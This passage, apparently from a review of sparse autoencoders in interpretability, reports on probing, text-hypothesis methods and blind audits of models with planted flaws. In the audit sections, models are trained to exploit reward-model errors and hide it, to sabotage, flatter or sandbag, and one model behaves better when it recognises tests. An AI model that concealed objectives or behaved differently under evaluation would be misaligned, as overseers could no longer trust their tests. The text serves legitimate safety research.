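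Results on deception are closer. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that latents and raw activations from Gemma-2-27B performed similarly at detecting lies. The choice of training examples mattered far more than the choice between latents and activations. On another model, a linear probe trained on other kinds of lie had an AUC of 0.14 at detecting when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, so it usually scored lies lower than honest answers. A probe reached 0.94 when it was trained on examples from the same dataset as these denials and applied to the model's response to a follow-up question.

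*HalluSAE* (2026) reports that a change of subject worsens detection of a model's made-up statements less when the detector uses SAE latents than when it uses raw activation statistics. The paper attributes its gains partly to its method of tracing these errors to particular latents, so the SAE alone does not account for the gains.

### New combinations of concepts

Linear probes have a weakness that a good sparse code could avoid. In the plane with three directions, for example, a linear probe cannot always detect whether A is present. A at strength 0.5 with B or C at strength 2 gives the points (−0.5, 1.73) and (−0.5, −1.73). B or C alone at strength 1 gives (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All four points lie on one vertical line, with the two that contain A on the outside, so no linear classifier can separate them from the other two. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that training data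 with only some combinations of concepts can hide this problem, and that the probe then fails when new combinations appear.

The simple SAE from that example fails too. On (−0.5, 1.73), its reading for A is −0.5, which σ sets to zero, and its reading for B is 1.75. B alone at strength 1.75 produces the same latents, so no probe on those latents could detect A. Searching for the smallest set of directions that adds up to the activation recovers A at 0.5 and B at 2. This search takes many steps for each input, whereas an SAE encodes each input in one.

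In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, such a search with the true directions predicted labels on new combinations with about 97% accuracy, regardless of the number of concepts. When it learned its own directions, it scored 0.92 against 0.83 for linear probes with up to 500 concepts, but scored lower than the probes with many more. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

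In the conference version, the researchers attributed the SAEs' failure here to the one-step encoder, because searching with the SAE's own dictionary greatly improved the results. In the revised version, they attribute it to the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong, and report that the search does not close the gap. On Gemma-2-2B, the search with a separately learned dictionary reached 95.79%, slightly above the linear probe's 95.62%. But those datasets contain no deliberately new combinations, and no public benchmark of ordinary text withholds known ones. No one has yet tested whether linear probes on real language models have this weakness, or whether a better dictionary would help.

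## Finding patterns nobody has labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have done badly on tasks that start from a known concept and well on tasks that look for an unknown one. Detection, steering and unlearning start from a known concept, because the researcher supplies it. A publisher who wants to learn what makes people click on a headline is looking for an unknown one. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question.

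Researchers attribute SAEs' poor results on known concepts to information lost in reconstruction and to strong competition from prompting. When the concepts are unknown, an SAE provides a list short enough to search, and the cases it misses matter less. Suppose a latent labelled "expresses surprise" fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It would be a poor detector, but its label gives researchers a concept to test, and a language model can then check every headline for surprise without using the latent.

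That check catches wrong suggestions but not missing ones. If absorption or an unlucky seed leaves the dictionary without a suitable latent, no later step will reveal that the concept is missing. The argument also doesn't show that SAEs are better than other ways of suggesting concepts, such as asking a language model to read the texts.

### From texts to tested hypotheses

The same five researchers had built one of their two main examples themselves. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for features of a text that predict an outcome:

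1. An embedding model turns each text into a single list of 1,536 numbers.
2. A TopK SAE learns to rebuild these lists. It can be small, because it only has to cover one kind of text.
3. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
4. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the description that best predicts the latent's activity on a sample of 200 texts.
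5. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a second regression tests whether the marks predict the outcome.

Step 5 doesn't use the SAE, so a hypothesis has to succeed on its wording alone.

The team tried this on three datasets of texts with known outcomes: pairs of headlines for the same article, and which one drew more clicks; restaurant reviews, and their star ratings; and speeches in the US Congress, and the speaker's party. It compared its method with three others. BERTopic is a topic model, which groups similar texts. HypoGeniC uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table counts those confirmed on held-out texts.

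| | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Cost on the speeches | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 | $11.02 |
| Time on the speeches | 18 minutes | 15 hours | 3 minutes | 9.6 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more even though they used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because they check their hypotheses against every training text. HypotheSAEs needs a language model only for the 20 chosen latents. With one attempt at each description instead of three, it cost $0.15, less than the topic model, and 14 of its 20 hypotheses were still confirmed on the speeches. The 18 minutes include training the SAE, so the usual objection that SAEs take a lot of training up front hardly applies.

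The costs exclude step 5, which every method needs. Choosing among the three descriptions took 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o-mini and cost about $1.14. At the same rate, checking 20 hypotheses on 12,000 held-out speeches takes 240,000 judgements and costs about $23, far more than finding the hypotheses.

The conference version of the paper adds a comparison that isolates the SAE's contribution. The researchers kept the other steps and replaced the latents with raw embedding entries, principal components, or the units of a small network trained to predict the outcome.

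| Source of the 20 features | Confirmed, out of 60 | Average predictive score | Accuracy of descriptions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding entries | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Network units | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |

The SAE barely improves prediction, which fits the probing results. It yields 50% more hypotheses than the raw embedding because its latents are easier to describe and overlap less. HypotheSAEs produces 21 more hypotheses than NLParam. Raw embedding entries produce six more than NLParam, so the SAE accounts for the other 15. Three researchers rated the confirmed hypotheses about headlines and speeches, and judged 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable. The next best method, BERTopic, had 7.

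When the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics, HypotheSAEs found two of the topics exactly and described the other three slightly too narrowly or too broadly. On the headlines, however, a classifier using every latent had an AUC 0.08 lower than one using the raw embedding, so some of what predicts clicks was missing from the candidate patterns. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

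### How many latents would pass by luck

Searching thousands of latents for a pattern will always turn some up. Suppose that none of the 4,096 latents in the speech SAE had anything to do with party. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each would still have a one in 20 chance of appearing to matter:

expected false discoveries = 4,096 × 0.05 ≈ 205

A researcher who reported the best 20 would have 20 impressive results, all of them false.

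Held-out texts solve this because they played no part in choosing the 20. Movva and colleagues also divided the threshold by the number of hypotheses, a precaution known as the Bonferroni correction, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. If all 20 were false, the expected number to pass would be

20 × 0.0025 = 0.05

or 0.15 over the three datasets, compared with the 45 that did pass. Applying the same correction to all 4,096 latents at once would have required a threshold of about 0.000012, which many weak but real effects would miss.

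The protection depends on keeping the two sets of texts separate. Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both sets and kept excerpts from the same speech in the same set. Anyone who rewrites a description after seeing the held-out result needs new texts to test it on.

A hypothesis can also pass the test and still mislead. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a confirmed predictor of a Republican speaker, probably because Republicans then controlled Congress and managed its routine business. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts step 3 to account for other variables the researcher names, which could remove some patterns like this one. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) keeps many more candidates and pairs the SAE with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

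### Comparing collections of text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare collections of text without training a new SAE. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and a public SAE with 65,536 latents, and record each latent's highest value in that text. These values form an embedding whose entries have labels. Llama only processes the texts, so any model or person can have written them.

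The researchers compare how often each latent fires in two models' answers to find how the answers differ. They relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences and have a language model condense the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. They then use a second request to check each hypothesis against every answer. For example, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

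For comparison, a language model read pairs of answers to the same prompt, listed the differences, and then summarised or clustered them. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the language-model methods used two to eight times as many tokens. The SAE saves tokens partly because its reading of each answer can be reused. Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 comparisons. The SAE reads each model's answers once, for a total of ten sets, while a language model that reads both sides of every comparison reads 90. The token counts exclude training the SAE and writing its original labels.

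Two months later, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, reported that an improved language-model method performed about as well as an SAE-based one and usually found more abstract differences. They judged the methods on whether the differences held for new data and on how interesting and abstract they were. Jiang and colleagues had also noticed that their SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while language models found broad qualities, such as flawed reasoning. The best argument for the SAE on this task is its lower cost, but the ratio of two to eight applies to the earlier baselines.

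The SAE had a clearer advantage in finding unexpected pairs of properties. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model found them only in some orderings of the texts. The risk of false discoveries is much greater with pairs, since the 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion of them. The researchers kept only pairs that occurred together very often and had dissimilar labels, then had a language model check a sample against the texts.

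They used the same method on 10,000 examples from the data used to finetune Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase, and that it also did so on some coding questions. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern.

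Jiang and colleagues also used the SAE embeddings for search, where they generally matched or beat the alternatives. In search the user names the property, so by the argument of Peng, Movva and colleagues an SAE should have no special advantage. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Together with Kempf and colleagues' result, this suggests that whether a concept is known in advance only roughly predicts whether an SAE will help. The SAE did well on a known concept that its dictionary happened to contain, but was not clearly better in quality on an open-ended search that a language model could also do.

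### One description for a whole answer

Taking each latent's highest value favours latents that respond to particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train an SAE on the averages:

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn. Averaging over the turn largely cancels details that change from token to token, while the topic and tone remain. For a 250-token answer, an ordinary SAE with 128 active latents per token gives 32,000 values to look through, and the turn-averaged SAE gives about 128. Training a turn-averaged SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct took six H100-hours.

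In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's main latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while one of the turn-averaged SAE's was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand, but they also ran tests on 2,000 turns. In one test, a language model acting as judge saw only the latents' labels and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. It was right 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95.0% with the ordinary one, whose labels often mention distinctive words. When asked to choose the more complete description, it preferred the turn-averaged labels 79.7% of the time. Anthropic, where the work was done, gives 77% in its June 2026 summary and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

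The judge measured completeness against a summary that Claude had written after reading the turn. The test therefore used direct reading by a language model, the SAE's most obvious rival, as its standard. To be worth using instead, a turn-averaged SAE would have to describe large numbers of turns for less money or reveal something in the activations that the text does not show, and the completeness test measures neither.

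### An atlas of disease histories

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) applied SAEs to a small transformer trained on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The two SAEs, one per layer, produced 7,712 working latents. For each latent, the researchers looked for a simple rule that predicts when it fires, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". They scored the rules on held-out patients from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), and did the same for other ways of dividing up the activations.

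| Features | Median rule score | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.699 | 0.2% |
| Single entries of the activation | 0.751 | 80.9% |
| Principal components | 0.636 | 78.6% |
| Another learned dictionary | 0.300 | 7.5% |
| Random directions | 0.220 | 67.2% |

Single entries, which need no training, were slightly easier to describe than the latents. But the researchers had kept only each token's large values, and these captured less than a fifth of the variance. Only the SAE did well on both measures. Its scores show that it gives a faithful and fairly readable account of this model's activations, but not that the latents are medically meaningful. Antal and colleagues do not claim that clinicians would learn more from the latents than from simpler summaries. Only 53% of the latents that fired often enough to compare recurred in at least two of three training runs.

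A latent can appear to reveal a new medical pattern when it only reflects diagnoses that often occur together. For example, any latent for acid reflux will appear linked to gastritis, because many reflux patients have both. Antal and colleagues therefore calculated the share of gastritis to expect from the diagnoses on which each latent fires. For one reflux latent, the expected share was 31.2% and the actual share was 99.6%, so it responds specifically to reflux combined with gastritis. Another latent fired on self-reported illnesses dated 1 July, which is apparently the date entered when the real one is missing.

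The team also tried to identify patients with treatment-resistant depression, inferring treatment resistance from prescriptions. Average precision was 0.124 with the SAE's reconstructions, 0.127 with the original activations and 0.111 with conventional clinical variables, compared with about 0.065 for guessing. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the result doesn't show that the SAE improves the classification.

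### Baselines still missing

HypotheSAEs has been compared with other methods most thoroughly, but those methods date from 2024 or earlier. One of them, HypoGeniC, proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs wrote its descriptions with the stronger GPT-4o. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested an agent that can write code, count words, read samples and revise its own ideas. Such an agent wouldn't have to read every text, and the $1.29 that HypotheSAEs spent on the speeches would have paid for GPT-4o-mini to read about 14,000 of them once.

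Simple counts are also missing as a baseline. A list of the most repeated phrases in Tulu-3's training data would probably have included "I hope it is correct", and a chart of diagnoses by date would probably have shown the excess on 1 July. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of datasets also lacks the test that Movva and colleagues ran, which replaced the latents with principal components or raw activations and kept every other step the same.

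Repeating the HypotheSAEs search with a second seed would take minutes, and any new hypotheses could be checked on the held-out texts, as long as the significance threshold was adjusted for the extra tests. For the disease atlas, the most useful comparison would be to give some clinicians the SAE's descriptions and others ordinary tables of age, date and accompanying illness, then count the correct findings each group made in the same time.

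## Audits of models with hidden flaws

In a blind audit, one team trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it with a fixed set of tools. The first team can then check their conclusions. Audits, like searches of unlabelled data, should suit SAEs because the investigators do not know which concept to look for. SAEs helped human teams find one planted flaw, but an SAE added little when an AI agent investigated a larger collection of models.

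### Scoring an audit

The success rate is the share of investigations that name the planted flaw. The other measures are the time taken, the number of queries to the model, the number of false leads (suspected flaws that turn out not to be real) and the set-up cost, which includes training and labelling any SAE. If the set-up costs F and serves N investigations, and each investigation costs c to run and succeeds with probability p, then

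cost per success = (F / N + c) / p

Suppose an investigation costs $100 and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs an average of $250. A tool that adds $20 to each investigation and raises the success rate to 50% lowers this to $240, excluding the cost of building the tool. If the tool relies on a $6,000 dictionary, like the one in the earlier break-even example, the cost per success falls below $250 only after 1,200 investigations.

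An audit should also include models without hidden flaws, because a method with a high success rate can still raise many false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one in four chance of flagging neither.

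### The hidden-objective audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known blind audit. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such error was scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited other documented errors that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

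Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the objective. SAEs helped auditors trace suspicious behaviour to its source. Auditors could look up which latents were active during the behaviour, then find the training documents that activated those latents most strongly. Some of these documents described the reward-model errors.

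The contest cannot show how much the SAE contributed, because the losing team lacked both the training data and the weights. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the answer also tried a simpler baseline, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the revealing documents too, so an SAE was not necessary for finding the evidence.

The baseline also shows that this audit had an unusual shortcut, because the training data described the flaw in plain English. If a flaw came from thousands of slightly bad answers, no single document would describe it, and text search would be much less useful. Semantic search also needs a query and access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. An SAE can suggest queries, and its labels can come from text other than the training data. But no team had the weights without the training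 data, so the audit did not test the case where an SAE would be hardest to replace.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic considers both the interpretability tools and semantic search key to this success. Anthropic developed the agents on this challenge, so they may succeed less often on other models.

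### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one flaw gives little evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either ordinary finetuning on answers that did not reveal it or a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that did. The KTO models were harder to audit.

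The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

Three of the tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary answer. With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text; with user sampling, it writes the user's next message; and with prefilling, it continues an answer after the investigator supplies the first words. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the responses.

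| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they plot the overall success rate without printing the number. The logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activation into predicted words, also gave little benefit. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did better, as did steering with a vector derived from confessions. On document-trained models with the easier concealment training, the five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate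 from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Even at their best, these five tools did worse than the scaffolded prompting tools.

The SAE did help with one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and regulation led the agent to ask about policy. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time for a given model, but testing 56 models gave many chances for one to occur. The latents were clearly relevant, so the benefit was probably real. Other tools helped more, however. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

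The SAE may have been less useful to the agent because of how the agent received the latents. The tool returned a fixed list from 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not run the SAE on a suspicious answer, as the human auditors could. A flaw that appears only in particular situations might not show up on generic prompts. One model, for example, gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this flaw, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

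Prompting has not always exposed hidden flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. The AuditBench models may also be unusually easy to expose through prompting. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the easier concealment training, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles how they learned the behaviour. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

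### When evidence does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In the model that faked programming solutions, one active SAE latent concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model wrote answers that worked only for the given test cases. Judging whether evidence fits a known flaw is much easier than guessing the flaw from the evidence. Readability scores have the same limitation because a label can describe a latent accurately without suggesting what to test next.

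Other failures came from how the agent used its tools. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. On one group of models, this lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. A list of SAE latents could cause similar problems, because most of its entries are unrelated to the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several filters, including one that removed latents for syntax, to make the list short enough to use.

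A stronger agent might close some of this gap. The scoring doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas in a real audit someone would have to check all ten. It also gives no credit for finding a flaw that nobody planted. In an early version of the benchmark, faulty training data made some models continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. The researchers noticed this in the agent's transcripts, corrected the data and reran all the experiments.

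### Persona latents in misaligned models

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate a flaw that its researchers had caused without specifying it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for its cause:

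1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the original GPT-4o base model.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these latents and graded the answers.
4. They tested the 40 most effective latents at 15 strengths each and kept ten.

The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", fired on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Several other latents were related to sarcasm. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text, and that bad advice in one field strengthened the whole character.

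Wang and colleagues used steering to test whether the toxic persona latent had a causal effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this was not a held-out test, because they had chosen the latent using nine of those misaligned models. Models trained on some human-written datasets gave mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent answers without activating the latent much, so it is not a general detector of misalignment.

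The most promising result for audits is that the latent gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the score counts only answers that pass a strict threshold on 44 questions, so a finer score or more questions might also have given an earlier warning. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on misalignment but activated the latent more. Ordinary tests for deception and for sabotage of oversight also revealed the problem in that model.

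Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that elicited it. They also tried ranking the latents using only the training examples. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor who read those 100 labels could have noticed them. But confirming that they mattered would have required a test for the misbehaviour.

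Two later studies support the finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in every model tested, although most latents that changed had no apparent connection to alignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that latents for a helpful assistant became less active after the bad training, and links them causally to good behaviour.

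Simpler methods could have shown much of this. The 44 questions revealed the misalignment without an SAE, and some reasoning models wrote in their chains of thought that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. A difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers might have given a similar direction for steering. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. The SAE added labels that suggested an explanation. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, but they do not report how long either took.

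### Latent attribution

The latents that change most in training do not necessarily cause the misbehaviour, and finding them requires two versions of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address both problems with a method that estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. Let a be the activation on a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d_i the decoder column of latent i, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The latent's attribution is

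δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

A latent's attribution approximates how much the loss would rise if the activation contained only an average amount of the latent's direction. In an invented example, the reading along one latent's direction is 10 above average, but the gradient along it is zero, so its attribution is 0. Another latent's reading is only 3 above average, but its gradient is −0.1, so its attribution is 0.3. Ranking by activation would put the first latent above the second, even though the first had no effect on the answer. One gradient calculation gives the attributions of all 2 million latents, whereas removing them one at a time would take a separate run for each.

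In the first test, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become misaligned after training on false health information. They took 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and picked the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two. In the second, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They then checked the latents by steering. In both tests, more of the latents picked by attribution changed the behaviour than of the 100 picked by difference in activation, and their average effect was larger.

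The same latent ranked first in both tests. Its label, based on the text that activated it, described political argument, but steering with it produced violent and inflammatory language.

The comparison shows that attribution is a better way to choose among SAE latents, but not that the latents are needed. The formula uses the SAE's decoder columns but not its encoder, so it would work with any list of directions, including differences of means for traits that a researcher has named. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test the formula on other directions, nor did they test the difference of means that the 35 pairs of answers could have supplied directly.

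### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated a problem that nobody had planted. The model might be behaving well because it recognised tests, in which case the tests would overstate how well it would behave in use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives two reasons for investigating. As training went on, the model said more often that it was being tested, and related SAE latents became more active. The first change was visible in the model's answers without an SAE.

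Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot of the model, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final version. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten latents whose activity rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the activity. This was evidence that the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

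Anthropic tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by steering the model away from these directions in 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and it mentioned being tested over 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them raised misconduct to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength caused no misconduct, so disruption to the model alone does not explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering. On a test about financial crimes, steering caused no misconduct.

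Anthropic also tried two methods that need no SAE. One exaggerates the difference between the predictions of the new model and those of an older one:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

Here "new" and "old" are the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. The amplified model mentioned more often and earlier that it was being tested, which confirmed the trend independently of the SAE. The other method subtracts the activations on one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those on a contrasting prompt, such as "The following is a fictional scenario". Making four such vectors required eight short prompts. Suppressing them reduced mentions of testing, as suppressing the SAE latents did. In longer automated audits, Anthropic singled out the fictional-scenario vector and the latent for fake content for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. Their strengths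 were not matched, so the results do not show which was better.

Once researchers suspected test awareness, they could have tested its effect without an SAE. The SAE's distinctive contribution was to show which internal signals, or latents, had grown, including on prompts where the model had not yet written anything. These latents explained only a little of the model's ordinary behaviour, weakly predicting which of 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot would contain misconduct. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but it warns that this does not rule out deception.

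### What a finding costs

Every investigation in AuditBench ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens. Dividing that number by the success rate gives a rough estimate of 70,000 tokens per success with chat alone, 43,000 with scaffolded text completion and 112,000 with honesty steering. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, each success costs 35, 22 and 56 cents respectively. These figures leave out the text the agent read, the second model's prompts and the computation for running the target. The real advantage of scaffolding is smaller, because one large scaffolded request can produce 12,800 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters.

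For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the SAE reduced the number of tokens needed per success from 400,000 to 50,000, but scaffolded prefilling needed only about 27,000. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE from Goodfire, so they didn't have to train one.

Anthropic does not report the cost per run of its agents on the hidden-objective audit. Running agents in parallel raises the success rate from 13% to 42%, so if each agent costs the same, using more than three makes each success more expensive than with a single agent. The extra expense may still be worthwhile, because only about one in eight single-agent reports is correct and someone would have to identify it. The 90 minutes that one human team needed also excludes the work of preparing the SAE.

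OpenAI does not report the cost of its investigation, but it gives the size of the SAE and the amount of training text, 136 billion tokens. If GPT-4o's activations were as long as Gemma-2-2B's, training would take about 8 × 10^21 operations. That would cost roughly $50,000 at the speed and price of the 12-hour run in the cost section, excluding the cost of running GPT-4o on the text. GPT-4o's activations are probably longer, which would raise the figure, while code that skips inactive latents would lower it. Steering also required at least 70,000 graded answers, assuming one answer per question at each setting.

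Anthropic reports neither computing costs nor staff time for the Sonnet 4.5 study. None of these investigations recorded how long people spent reading latents. Reading the 100 labels that would have revealed the toxic persona would take over three hours at the two minutes per latent assumed earlier, and someone would have to repeat it for each new model.

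## Cheaper and newer ways to read activations

A better baseline can make an SAE no longer worthwhile by eliminating the savings that were meant to justify it, as in the earlier break-even example. Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2026. One is to read the model's own neurons, which requires no dictionary. Another takes far more compute to train than an SAE but describes an activation in whole sentences.

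### The model's own neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP. It expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and compresses the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 of them in each layer.

SAEs became popular because neurons looked unreadable. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But in Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, published in October 2026, about 90% of the neurons' "poles" (their strongly positive or strongly negative activations) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata treats these shares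 as rough, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

The most direct comparison with SAEs comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how few units of each kind could account for a model's behaviour. The task was to continue phrases such as "The parents" with a verb in the right number ("are", not "is"). They ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of phrases, kept the top few, set the rest to their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. If m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, then

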